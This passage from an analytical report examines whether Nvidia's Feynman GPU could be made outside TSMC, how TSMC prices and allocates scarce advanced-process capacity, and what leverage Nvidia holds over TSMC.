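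If the package contains N3P, only evidence from before 22 March 2026 could show whether Nvidia had planned to mix process nodes or was forced to. Test chips would be especially useful. If Nvidia sent TSMC an N3P version of Feynman's lower die in 2025, it was already planning the mix. An A16 or N2P layout of the same die, abandoned in early 2026, would suggest a forced change.

Even if Nvidia abandoned a layout, that would not prove that capacity was the reason, since Nvidia might have changed process because of heat, cost or poor yields. Proving it would require comparing the number of A16 wafers Nvidia requested with the number TSMC offered. Nvidia's financial reports are unlikely to help, because they combine commitments for many products and suppliers. The companies would have to release the figures, or someone involved in the negotiations would have to describe them on the record.

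## Could Nvidia have the chips made elsewhere?

By 2028 Nvidia could probably move some of Feynman's packaging and a few of its simpler dies away from TSMC, but not the main compute dies. Besides TSMC, three companies make or plan to make chips on 2nm-class processes: Intel, Samsung and the Japanese start-up Rapidus. Press reports have linked Intel to the Feynman GPU, but neither Intel nor Nvidia has confirmed a deal.

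### What changing foundry involves

Engineers write most of a processor's logic as code that specifies what the circuits must do, and this code can be used with any foundry. Software then turns the code into a layout using a library of small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates and memory cells. Each library fits only one manufacturing process, so to switch foundries Nvidia would have to produce a new layout from a new library under new design rules, then check again that every signal arrives on time and every transistor gets enough voltage. Memory controllers and high-speed links take longer to move because engineers tune these analog circuits by hand for the transistors of a particular process.

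A compute die designed for A16, which supplies power from the back of the chip, would also need a new power network before Intel or Samsung could make it. Intel's 18A process supplies power from the back too, but through a different structure called PowerVia. Samsung's first two 2nm processes, SF2 and SF2P, supply it from the front.

The new foundry would then make test chips to check whether its electrical models match the real circuits. Correcting any mistakes would require another round of test chips, which takes months. Even good test chips are of little use for predicting yield in mass production, because a foundry raises its yield mainly by making many wafers and tracing the defects. If going from first design to full production takes three to five years, as Wei says, a compute die that Nvidia began designing for another foundry in March 2026 would reach full production between 2029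 and 2031.

### Why input/output dies and packaging move more easily

An input/output die gains little from the newest process, so Nvidia could accept a somewhat worse one. The die exchanges data with the compute dies through a fixed interface, so engineers can replace it without changing the neighbouring dies, as long as the contacts stay in the same places. Nvidia could also have TSMC make a second version as a backup. The main difficulty is that much of an input/output die is analog circuitry, which takes the most work to move to another process.

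Small dies also have higher yields on an immature process. If 70% of 100 mm² dies work, a simple model of random defects predicts that 24% of 400 mm² dies and about 6% (0.7⁸) of 800 mm² dies will work. Spare circuits raise these yields, but a defect rate that is acceptable for an input/output die can still be far too high for a large compute die.

Nvidia could switch packaging companies without changing the transistor layout, because packaging starts with finished dies. Intel's EMIB connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges set into the package's substrate, whereas TSMC's CoWoS puts an interposer under all the dies. Nvidia would still have to choose between them before tape-out, because the dies' contacts must suit the bridges.

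Intel's other method, Foveros, stacks compute dies on a base die. The lower dies in Feynman's GPU would be harder to make elsewhere than separate input/output dies beside it, because the dies in a stack have many connections between them.

### The reports about Intel and Feynman

Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel, about four days of Nvidia's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. WhatPSU's *NVIDIA's "Feynman" AI GPU to Leverage Both TSMC and Intel Foundry Technologies* puts the stake at 5%. According to Mujtaba, Intel will build PC chips containing Nvidia graphics, as well as Xeon CPUs that connect to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's link between processors. Neither product requires Intel to make Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

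Nvidia has also tried Intel's 18A process. *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot* (James, 2026) reports that a US defence programme paid Nvidia and other companies to run test chips on it. Nvidia's engineers should therefore know more about 18A than an ordinary prospective customer, though running test chips is a much smaller step than placing an order.

In January 2026, two months before the cnYES story, DigiTimes reported that Nvidia was exploring a role for Intel in Feynman itself. According to WhatPSU's summary of the report, TSMC would make the core of the GPU on A16, and Intel would make the remaining silicon on 18A or its next process, 14A, and package the chip in the United States with EMIB. The A16 part would account for about 75% of the chip's value. That figure doesn't show how many wafers Intel would make, because a wafer of compute dies is worth far more than a wafer of input/output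 dies.

The DigiTimes story is hard to reconcile with the cnYES one, in which TSMC would make the less critical parts on its N3P process. The two stories may have described different dies, or Nvidia may have been considering both foundries for the same die.

On 23 July, an anonymous X account called "bubble boi" claimed that a deal had been made. It said Nvidia was the unnamed customer behind Intel's rising investment and Feynman was the product, but offered no evidence beyond calling its source "bulletproof". Mujtaba combined the post with remarks from Intel's earnings call that day. On the call, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, attributed the spending to confidence in customers "across all of our business units" and declined to name any. Those units include the ones that sell Intel's own CPUs, so higher spending doesn't imply a large foundry customer, let alone Nvidia.

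Nine days earlier, *Intel Foundry Snags AMD, NVIDIA, and OpenAI as Design Wins* (Mujtaba, 2026) had listed Nvidia among the customers for 18A and 14A. Later evidence makes it look doubtful that Nvidia had a wafer contract by July. In September, TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* listed Nvidia among eight companies reportedly still evaluating 14A. On 18 November, Tan said that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customer will use 18A-P, an improved version of 18A.

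If Tan meant this literally, Nvidia had not signed a contract for 18A wafers in July. Nvidia could be the customer that signed in November, but Stan mentions unconfirmed reports linking Apple to 18A-P, and Intel has not named the customer. "First" may also have a narrow meaning, since the Japanese chip designer Socionext had said in August that it would use 18A-P.

The packaging half of the claim is more plausible. In October, Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, predicted that Nvidia would use Foveros for AI GPUs from the second half of 2028, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az NVIDIA az Intel Foveros technológiáját használhatja* (2026). That date matches Feynman's expected launch, but this is one analyst's forecast, and Nvidia has announced no such plan.

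### What Intel could supply

Intel already uses 18A to make its Panther Lake PC processors in Arizona. Tan put the yield at 70% in November, but Rojas (2026) points out in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* that Tan did not specify which measure of yield he meant. If the figure is for small PC dies, it would not be enough for a large GPU die. Intel began risk production on 18A-P, making small batches to prove the process, only in June 2026. An input/output die on 18A-P for late 2028 would be feasible if Nvidia had begun the design by about the end of 2026.

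Intel's 14A process will probably be ready too late for Feynman's launch. *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Intel plans to start raising output in 2028, and HardverFokusz.hu suggests this will happen in the second half of the year. Wafers started in July 2028 would become finished processors between November 2028 and January 2029. A later version of Feynman could use 14A more easily.

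Intel may not have much capacity to offer either. James (2026) describes in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* how the company cancelled factories in three countries and then ran short of capacity. Intel needs its advanced lines for its own processors, and in November it promised Microsoft several years' supply of Xeon CPUs. It has not disclosed how many wafers it could make for outside customers in 2028.

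Intel's packaging business is further along. Microsoft announced in November that it would use Intel's EMIB packaging for its Azure chips. TechPowerUp's *Microsoft to Use Intel's EMIB Advanced Packaging Technology* identifies the version as EMIB-T, which adds vertical connections through silicon. HardverFokusz.hu also repeats reports that Google has chosen EMIB-T. In July, Mujtaba reported EMIB yields of up to 98%, which would be better than the 65–95% that Epoch AI assumes for Blackwell packages. The comparison is loose because "up to" is the best case, and a simple package is easier to assemble than a stacked GPU with many HBM chips. Microsoft gave no production date, so it is unclear how much of Intel's packaging capacity will be free in 2028.

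### Samsung

Samsung already makes Nvidia's LP30, a relative of Feynman's LP40. In 2020, it also made Nvidia's GeForce RTX 30 gaming GPUs on an 8nm process, while TSMC made the data-centre GPU of the same generation. Nvidia can work with two foundries at once, but in both cases it gave them separate products, which is simpler than dividing one GPU between them.

Samsung's 2nm yield remains the main doubt. 鲍, in *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*, relays figures that unnamed industry sources gave to the Korean outlet ChosunBiz:

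| Date | Reported yield on Samsung's 2nm process |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | About 30% |
| January 2026 | 50–59% |
| August 2026 | About 55% |
| Late September 2026 | Nearly 60% |

Yet in November 2025, TrendForce cited the same outlet as reporting a yield of 55–60% and a target of 70% by the end of that year. Either Samsung made almost no progress in ten months or some of the figures are wrong.

The first chip Samsung mass-produced on 2nm was the Exynos 2600, a phone processor, so these yields probably describe small dies. If 60% of 100 mm² dies work, the simple model predicts 13% for a 400 mm² die and less than 2% for an 800 mm² one. The Exynos 2600 also drew more power than Qualcomm's latest chip on the same tasks in some tests, according to 鲍. Samsung says SF2P will use 25% less power than SF2 or run 12% faster, and aims to start production in 2026. TrendForce reports that Samsung has postponed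 its 1.4nm process from 2027 to 2029, so Nvidia can't count on a newer Samsung process for Feynman's launch.

Samsung's chipmaking capacity is also filling up. The title of Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* refers to a $16.5 billion deal with Tesla. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) reports that deliveries of Tesla's AI5 chip depend on Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas. Samsung said on its July earnings call that it expected to win more than twice as many 2nm projects in 2026 as in 2025 and was in talks with Broadcom, according to *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks* (Chen, 2026).

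Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle*, thought Samsung's whole foundry business could be running near capacity by the second half of 2026. By December, Amazon and Google were reportedly considering Samsung as well (Lee, 2026, *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). Nvidia would have to compete with them for any capacity Samsung adds.

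### Rapidus

Rapidus can't help with Feynman's launch. It has not begun commercial production, and its business plan schedules the first 2nm chips for between October 2027 and March 2028. DigiTimes reports that Rapidus plans to make 6,000 wafers a month at first and about 25,000 a month after a year. In late September, Wallstreetcn, the site that published 鲍's article, reported that TSMC was aiming for 120,000 wafers a month at 2nm by the end of 2026.

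Even that start will not include the chips Nvidia needs. On 3 December, a Rapidus spokesperson said production of some advanced chips would slip to the year ending March 2029 or later, because potential customers were asking for higher specifications (凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026)). Rapidus had planned to issue two design kits at once, but the standard kit, for chips in cars and robots, will now come first, while the kit for AI data centres needs more work (Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026)).

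Rapidus also reportedly has trouble making working SRAM, which every large processor needs (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported in July that the company had 60 potential customers, but none had committed to large orders.

### How much of Feynman could leave TSMC by 2028

| Part | Could another company make it for 2028? | Likeliest alternative |
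|---|---|---|
| GPU compute dies | Almost certainly not | None |
| Dies stacked under the compute dies | Unlikely | Intel |
| Separate input/output dies | Possibly | Intel (18A-P) or Samsung |
| Final GPU packaging | Possibly, for part of the output | Intel |
| LP40 companion chip | Possibly; Nvidia has not named a manufacturer | Samsung |

If separate input/output dies make up 10–20% of the processor silicon in a Feynman GPU, then roughly that share is the most that could be made outside TSMC by the end of 2028. The actual share is likely to be lower, because TSMC would probably keep making at least some of these dies. A reasonable estimate is a 40% chance that Intel makes or packages part of the Feynman GPUs shipped by then, and less than a 5% chance that any company other than TSMC makes their compute dies.

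Moving the input/output dies would do little to ease the reported A16 shortage. Nvidia had good reason to put those dies on an older process anyway, so the move would mostly free 3nm or 5nm wafers. Intel's packaging would ease the separate CoWoS shortage, but would help only if TSMC could supply enough dies to package.

The other foundries cannot expand quickly either. They all need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In October, ASML began allocating these machines among its customers, according to DigiTimes.

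### Whether a little-used alternative helps Nvidia bargain

A second foundry gives Nvidia little leverage while TSMC's capacity is short, because TSMC would lose very little if Nvidia left. In the earlier example, customers want 140 wafers for every 100 that TSMC can make, so Nvidia could withdraw orders for 40 before any machine stood idle. Threatening to take packaging elsewhere would give Nvidia even less leverage, since Wei has said he welcomes competitors who can do some of that work. An alternative supplier is therefore unlikely to get Nvidia cheaper A16 wafers, or more of them, for Feynman.

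Having chips made elsewhere could matter more for the generation after Feynman. Nvidia will choose a process for that generation while TSMC is preparing A14 and Intel is starting 14A, and by then TSMC may have enough capacity to worry about filling it. Nvidia would have a stronger bargaining position if it had already shipped an input/output die made by Intel, because its engineers would have a working design library and real yield data. TSMC has less reason to take an evaluation of Intel's process seriously, since eight companies are reportedly evaluating it.

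Keeping this option open takes engineers' time and test chips, and Nvidia may lose some performance, but the expense is small compared with its revenue. The option also offers some protection if an earthquake or a conflict interrupts production in Taiwan, although Intel could not replace the A16 dies.

Nvidia may gain more if other companies move chips away from TSMC than if it moves its own. If Apple moves some chips to Intel, or Amazon and Google move some to Samsung, that will free up 2nm wafers at TSMC, which Nvidia can bid for without redesigning anything.

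## What power does limited capacity give TSMC over its customers?

TSMC can raise prices without losing orders, and it decides which customers get its scarce wafers and how much new capacity to build. In March 2026 MarketBeat, a stock-market news site, and other commentators argued that the Feynman episode showed TSMC was the stronger party, but the episode is poor evidence for this because Nvidia probably planned to mix processes anyway. TSMC's behaviour during the rest of 2026 is better evidence. It charged less than the shortage would have allowed but became more selective about whom it supplied.

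TSMC has no rival of similar size. It took a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9%, and the Chinese foundry SMIC had 5.4% (Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026)). These figures cover old processes as well as new ones, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the most advanced chips.

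### How much TSMC has raised its prices

The March stories about Feynman repeated an older claim that TSMC would raise prices for four years. In December 2025, the Economic Daily News reported that TSMC had told customers to expect annual increases on advanced processes from 2026 to 2029, starting on 1 January. Analysts cited by the newspaper expected 3–10% in 2026, depending on the process, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Raise Sub-3nm Prices 3-10% in 2026* (2025). If all four increases fell in that range, prices in 2029 would be 13–46% higher than in 2025.

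By June 2026, TSMC had told customers it would raise prices on every process from 7nm onwards, according to Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*. Customers had expected an increase only on 3nm, which brought in a quarter of TSMC's wafer revenue, but the increase covered processes that brought in three quarters. Culpium's sources gave conflicting figures, mostly between 5% and 10%, and it is unclear whether these came on top of the January increase. The sources also said that managers had been telling sales staff since early in the year to find ways to charge more, after they saw memory makers do so. TSMC replied that its pricing was "strategic, not opportunistic".

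In July, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that TSMC planned to raise base prices for advanced processes by 5–10% in 2027, and to charge customers a further 10–15% for any high-performance chip capacity beyond what they had originally agreed (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*). If Nvidia's needs keep growing, the surcharge could matter more to it than the base increase.

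| Period | Reported increase | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| From January 2026 | 3–10% | Analysts cited by the Economic Daily News |
| From mid-2026 | About 5–10% | Culpium's unnamed sources |
| 2027, base price | 5–10% | Unnamed people cited by Nikkei |
| 2027, extra high-performance capacity | A further 10–15% | Unnamed people cited by Nikkei |
| 2028 and 2029 | Size unknown | Economic Daily News |

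Some of the increase covers TSMC's own costs. In *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다*, 박 (2026) cites Nikkei's explanation that materials, equipment and new factories abroad had become more expensive. TSMC was also considering raising prices in stages to ease the burden on customers.

Smaller chip designers may face larger increases. In November, Taiwanese design firms were receiving notices that wafer prices would rise by 10% to more than 20% in 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). These notices came from other foundries as well as TSMC, so they don't contradict Nikkei's figures. Firms that couldn't pass the increase on would lose 4–5 percentage points of gross margin, and some were prepared to drop products. Nvidia can pass on the cost much more easily.

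### Why customers queue instead of paying more

If TSMC sold its wafers to the highest bidders, the price would rise until customers wanted only as many as it could make. A long queue therefore suggests that the price is too low to balance supply and demand.

In the earlier example, a $30,000 A16 wafer provides enough dies for about 14 accelerators. Raising the wafer price by 10% would add about $200 to the cost of an accelerator that sells for $30,000 or more, so it would hardly reduce Nvidia's orders.

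If TSMC charged whatever the market would bear, phone makers would probably cut their orders first, because many of them could not survive a fivefold price increase that Nvidia could. A 2nm wafer that now costs $27,000 provides about 580 working phone processors of 100 mm², assuming the same defect rate. At five times the price, each phone processor would cost about $190 more to make, and an accelerator would cost about $8,300 more.

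On TSMC's July call, Wei gave a similar reason for restraint. Asked about pricing, he said customers could not survive a sudden increase to four or five times the current price, and added, "I don't want to squeeze them out from the market." TSMC benefits from appearing generous, but its price increases have been small compared with those of memory makers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron raised prices by 65–90% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Culpium.

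The queue may exaggerate how far TSMC's prices are below the market level. If customers request 140 wafers for every 100 available, each might expect to receive five sevenths of its request. A company that needs 100 would then have a reason to ask for 140, and inflated orders could account for the whole shortage. TSMC's booking payments and data-centre checks limit such over-ordering. Cloud companies have also told their investors that they could sell more computing than they can supply, so much of the shortage is probably real.

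TSMC has several reasons to charge less than it could. One is that overcharging customers would bring a one-time profit but make them more willing to pay for a second supplier next time. TSMC could demand a much higher price once a chip's layout is finished, because the designer can't easily leave by then. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Wei often describes customers' trust as one of TSMC's main advantages.

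TSMC's higher prices also help its competitors. The DigiTimes article *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) describes a discussion about whether Intel could raise its own prices as a result. More income would help Intel pay for the factories and engineers it needs to compete. Driving phone makers away now would also leave TSMC with fewer customers to fill its factories if AI demand fell.

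TSMC can earn a great deal without charging the full market price. Culpium estimated that the mid-2026 increases would apply to nearly $70 billion of sales in the second half of the year, so an average increase of 5% would bring in about $3.5 billion. Tom's Hardware also said in *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for all advanced nodes* that TSMC does not need increases as steep as the memory makers' to improve its margins.

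The reported surcharge for 2027 would move TSMC closer to market pricing. TSMC would keep planned orders at the base price and charge more only for additional wafers, much as it already does for rush orders. Customers would then have a reason to ask for fewer extra wafers.

### How TSMC decides who gets wafers

TSMC doesn't allocate capacity by price, so it has to use some other method. It has not published a ranking of its customers or a formula for dividing capacity. Most of what is known comes from unnamed suppliers and from Wei's answers to analysts.

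Size and early booking clearly help customers secure capacity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging capacity. But TSMC also adjusts its allocation as customers' plans change. Amazon's cloud business had recently sent in more AI chip designs, and its chip design unit, Annapurna, was getting more 3nm capacity.

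In November, Commercial Times reported that TSMC also sets a credit limit for each customer, based on its balance sheet, past losses, the competitiveness of its products and its long-term prospects. Customers must pay cash for any part of an order above the limit, and some must pay in advance to secure capacity. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 relays this report in *什么信号？台积电调整产能分配机制* (2026) and adds that TSMC considers how far customers' data-centre projects have progressed, and has sent staff to the United States to check.

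These rules make it harder for companies with little cash to get wafers, even if they have good designs. Firms such as MediaTek, GUC and Alchip help cloud companies develop their own chips. They pay TSMC when the wafers are finished but get paid only after the chips have been packaged and delivered, so a larger order ties up more money. All three have been raising funds. People in the industry expect large AI projects to get wafers first and small ones to have more trouble getting them.

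According to the same article, Wei has said that TSMC generally doesn't let customers sublet or auction their capacity. This lets TSMC choose who gets it. If Nvidia could resell an A16 slot, any company could pay to skip the queue, and Nvidia would keep the difference between TSMC's price and the market price. Resale would also reveal how much TSMC was undercharging.

### What the shortage does to Nvidia's rivals

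A shortage tends to protect the company that already has the most capacity. A rival with a better or cheaper chip can't win many customers if it can't get enough wafers. AMD's newest accelerator needs both 2nm and 3nm wafers, so a shortage of either would limit how many AMD could sell.

Google and Meta face the same limit as they expand their own chip programmes. In mid-March 2026, Commercial Times reported that demand for Google's TPUs was rising rapidly because they cost less to own and run for large AI workloads. Meta planned four new chips over two years. The same report said that Nvidia was reducing early production of Rubin because of a shortage of HBM4, the latest high-bandwidth memory. Rather than release the capacity, Nvidia was using it to make more Blackwell GPUs, according to the report (Benzinga's *Nvidia Rubin GPU Faces Possible Delay As HBM4 Supply Falls Short*).

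Extra Blackwell orders could have kept capacity from Nvidia's rivals, but probably not the 3nm wafers that Google and Amazon wanted most, because Blackwell uses 4nm and Rubin uses 3nm. Both generations need CoWoS packaging, so the orders would have used packaging capacity that Nvidia might otherwise have given up.

TSMC's credit limits may also favour Nvidia. Google has plenty of money, but it develops its TPUs with partners that include MediaTek, which has had to raise funds. Google could solve this by paying for the wafers itself or sharing the cost. But the checks on data centres could work against Nvidia, because some of its GPUs go to smaller cloud companies with heavy debts. Four such listed companies had net debt of about 7.5 times their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, compared with 0.1 times for six large technology companies.

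TSMC has no obvious interest in helping Nvidia keep rivals out. When asked in July whether TSMC depended too much on a few large customers, Wei said he was not concerned and pointed to the many new companies in AI. Amazon's larger share of 3nm shows that TSMC is willing to give some of them more capacity. Companies that still can't get enough have to look elsewhere. In July, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that demand was moving to other foundries and to packaging and testing companies.

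### Is TSMC's caution holding back the AI industry?

In *TSMC Risk*, published in January 2026, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called TSMC a "de facto brake" on AI. TSMC's investment stayed flat after ChatGPT's release, while the large cloud companies greatly increased theirs. By late 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were all telling investors that they could use more capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's chips, not electricity, were their bottleneck.

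Thompson accepts that TSMC has been acting rationally. Almost all of a foundry's costs are for buildings and equipment, which it must pay for even if nobody orders chips. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about spending $52–56 billion and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". The money would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, so TSMC was betting on demand in 2028 and 2029.

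Demand had recently changed faster than TSMC could build. TSMC sharply increased investment in 2021 because of pandemic chip shortages and high hopes for 5G phones. Phone and PC makers then had too many chips and cut their orders. TSMC's revenue fell in 2023, just when it needed to start building for 2026.

TSMC and its customers want different amounts of capacity because TSMC loses money on capacity it doesn't sell. Suppose a wafer sells for $30,000. The capacity to make it costs $10,000 whether or not anyone uses it, and making the wafer costs another $5,000. TSMC gains $15,000 if it sells the wafer and loses $10,000 if it doesn't, so the extra capacity is worth building only if the chance of a sale is above 40%.

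Now suppose Nvidia would earn $200,000 from the wafer after paying all costs except the wafer itself. For Nvidia and TSMC together, the capacity is worth building if the chance of needing it is above about 5%. Nvidia would therefore like TSMC to prepare for a boom that TSMC considers unlikely.

Spare capacity could also lower the price of the wafers TSMC sells. If one idle wafer in ten allowed customers to negotiate a 10% discount on the other nine, TSMC would lose another $27,000. It would then need a 71% chance of selling the extra wafer. The figures are assumed, but they show that TSMC can have good reason to leave some demand unmet even when its customers would profit greatly from more capacity.

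Thompson mainly argues that TSMC avoids the risk of empty factories by leaving cloud companies with the risk of lost sales. He thinks only competition will change this, not pleading with TSMC. He therefore argues that cloud companies and chip designers should help make Intel or Samsung a credible alternative, even though switching is expensive and risky. TSMC would invest more if it feared losing business, and its competitor's factories would add further capacity.

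Customers could also take on more of the risk by paying for capacity in advance. At the end of June 2026, TSMC held NT$234 billion in advance payments, about $7.3 billion at the exchange rate it used for its forecasts. That is around 12% of its planned capital spending for the year, so TSMC was still carrying most of the risk.

TSMC has become less cautious since Thompson wrote in January. When it raised its 2026 spending plan in July, Wei attributed the increase partly to pressure from customers. Their requests therefore seem to have had more effect than Thompson expected, though Wei also said TSMC always considers its competitors when it plans capacity. Thompson revised his argument in April, according to notes on his follow-up article, *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026).

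Even with more wafers, AI would have faced other limits in 2026. A memory shortage caused Nvidia's reported cut to Rubin production. In June, Wei said restrictions were "everywhere" and the whole supply chain had been unprepared for AI's growth (Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Thompson is probably right that TSMC's low investment in 2023 and 2024 slowed the industry, but it is hard to say by how much, because other shortages would have appeared if TSMC had made more chips.

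### Did TSMC use its power over Feynman?

There is no evidence that TSMC withheld A16 wafers to put pressure on Nvidia. Such pressure would normally come with a demand, such as a higher price or a promise not to use Intel, and none of the reports describes one. According to Malik's account of the cnYES story, Nvidia and TSMC agreed on the split between A16 and N3P.

TSMC would also have had little to gain from pushing part of Feynman onto N3P, a cheaper process. If Nvidia was still the only A16 customer, the move could have left some A16 equipment idle. Wei told reporters in June that "we are trying not to become the bottleneck" and that TSMC was itself short of chipmaking equipment.

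A shortage still gives TSMC choices that affect Nvidia. If A16 and N2 share machines, TSMC has to divide the machines' time among Nvidia, Apple, AMD and others. It could disappoint Nvidia by keeping its promises to the other customers. In March 2026, TSMC also had some control over supply for Feynman's launch, because Wei expected that year's investment to add capacity mainly in 2028 and 2029.

If Nvidia did have to redesign Feynman, there is perhaps a 10% chance that TSMC was deliberately using the shortage to win a concession. It is much more likely that TSMC had too little capacity and divided it in a way that left Nvidia short. That could have happened without anyone wanting it, but TSMC accepted that risk when it decided how much capacity to build.

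## What power does Nvidia have over TSMC?

Nvidia's power over TSMC comes mainly from placing very large orders very early. Nvidia probably accounts for more than a fifth of TSMC's sales, and it has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars in future business. TSMC considers Nvidia's plans when deciding what to build two or three years ahead. Once the factories are full, Nvidia can do little to get more A16 wafers from them.

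### How much of TSMC's business comes from Nvidia

TSMC's filings report sales to its largest customers without naming them, so analysts have to work out who they are. Culpium attributes $23.3 billion of TSMC's 2025 sales to Nvidia and $20.7 billion to Apple, or about 19% and 17% of the roughly $122 billion total.

Nvidia's share of TSMC's sales has probably grown since then. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, so its products cost it $29.2 billion, 92% more than a year earlier. TSMC's sales grew by about 41% over nearly the same period, from $33 billion a quarter to $47 billion. If Nvidia's payments to TSMC had risen in line with its other costs, Nvidia would now account for about 26% of TSMC's sales. But memory prices have risen much faster than wafer prices, so a reasonable guess is 20–25%. Apple is unlikely to have caught up,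 since smartphone chips of every brand made up only 21% of TSMC's sales in the third quarter.

TSMC could probably survive losing Nvidia while the shortage lasts, although losing a customer of that size would normally be a disaster for a supplier. If a quarter of the requests in the earlier example come from Nvidia, the other customers would still want 105 wafers for every 100 that TSMC can make. But the queue would almost disappear, and TSMC would lose most of its ability to raise prices and choose among customers, so much of its power over Apple and AMD depends on Nvidia's orders.

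### Who keeps the profit from an AI chip

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product. Nvidia's is 74.8%, compared with 62.3% for TSMC in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC's margin has changed since then, because higher prices raise it and the early cost of 2nm production lowers it, but a few points either way hardly affect the comparison.

The two percentages are fairly close, but they apply to very different amounts of money. At $30,000 per A16 wafer, the two dies in the earlier example cost about $2,070 per accelerator. Suppose TSMC also charges $1,000 for packaging, and Nvidia sells the accelerator for $30,000. At their usual margins, TSMC makes a gross profit of about $1,900 and Nvidia about $22,400, nearly 12 times as much. Memory and other parts account for the remaining costs of about $4,500.

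The totals are just as lopsided. Nvidia's gross profit for the quarter was about $87 billion, almost twice TSMC's sales to all its customers.

Nvidia keeps most of the profit, but that doesn't prove it forced TSMC to accept a low price. Nvidia can charge $30,000 for an accelerator because cloud companies badly want them. If TSMC doubled the price of a wafer, Nvidia's margin on the accelerator would fall by about 7 percentage points, and Nvidia would almost certainly still buy. TSMC's own reasons for holding prices down, such as keeping phone makers in business, explain Nvidia's larger share at least as well as pressure from Nvidia does.

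Gross margin also leaves out some costs. Nvidia's $9.2 billion of operating expenses in the quarter, including research, reduced its operating profit to 67% of revenue. TSMC's gross margin accounts for depreciation of its existing machines but not for the much larger amounts it is spending on new ones.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from the 74.8% it just reported to 71–72% next quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. At that revenue, the lower margin would reduce gross profit by $3.6–4.9 billion.

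TSMC's price rises can explain only a small part of this. Culpium estimates that an average increase of 5% would bring TSMC about $1.75 billion a quarter from all its customers. Even if the increase were 10% and Nvidia paid 25% of the total, it would pay less than $1 billion more a quarter. Memory is a more likely cause. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, so its customers may pay much of the difference.

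### How Nvidia's plans shape TSMC's

A foundry developing a new process needs an early customer with demanding chips. Test circuits show whether a transistor works, but some problems appear only when billions of transistors draw current together, as in a large GPU. If Nvidia and TSMC tested A16 together, as EBN News reported in 2025, Nvidia's engineers could ask for changes while TSMC was still settling the process, whereas later customers would have to accept the result.

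If Nvidia were the only customer, it could also threaten to use N2P instead and ask for a discount once TSMC had installed the equipment that only A16 needs. This is the hold-up problem in reverse, since TSMC would already have spent money it couldn't recover. The threat is limited because TSMC could probably use many of the other machines for N2, and Nvidia would have to redo its layouts. TSMC could also protect itself by asking for Nvidia's commitment before ordering the equipment.

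Some reports claim that Nvidia's release schedule determines when TSMC expands. Benzinga's August headline says Feynman is "forcing TSMC to race ahead", based on the DigiTimes report about faster work on two packaging plants. Nvidia probably does strongly influence packaging, because AI chips use most of the advanced kinds. But AMD and others also stack dies, and TSMC would be building packaging plants even without Feynman.

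The claim is also plausible for A16. TSMC is timing volume production to suit customers' product plans, so if Nvidia is the main customer, its launch date largely determines when TSMC needs to make the first wafers. Nvidia has less influence over the 2nm family as a whole, because Apple, Qualcomm and AMD are using it before Nvidia.

TSMC describes the relationship as joint planning. In Nvidia's November announcement about its supply chain, Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said that working with Nvidia helps TSMC plan for future technology and prepare its factories for new platforms. Any supplier would be expected to say at least this much in a customer's press release. The announcement gives capacity targets or amounts of money for several other suppliers, but not for TSMC.

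### What Huang said about TSMC's capacity

On 31 January 2026, about two weeks after TSMC announced its spending plan for the year, Jensen Huang hosted a dinner for executives from Nvidia's main suppliers. He said there that TSMC would have to work as hard as it could that year, according to an Economic Daily News report relayed by TrendForce. He also said that Nvidia's demand could require TSMC to more than double its capacity over ten years.

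Doubling total capacity in ten years requires growth of only 7.2% a year, whereas TSMC planned to expand 2nm capacity by 70% a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because total capacity includes old processes that AI accelerators don't use, but the remark was still a fairly mild demand. It may have been more useful as a forecast, because TSMC's main fear is building factories that nobody needs, and its largest customer was saying publicly that it expected to need them for a decade.

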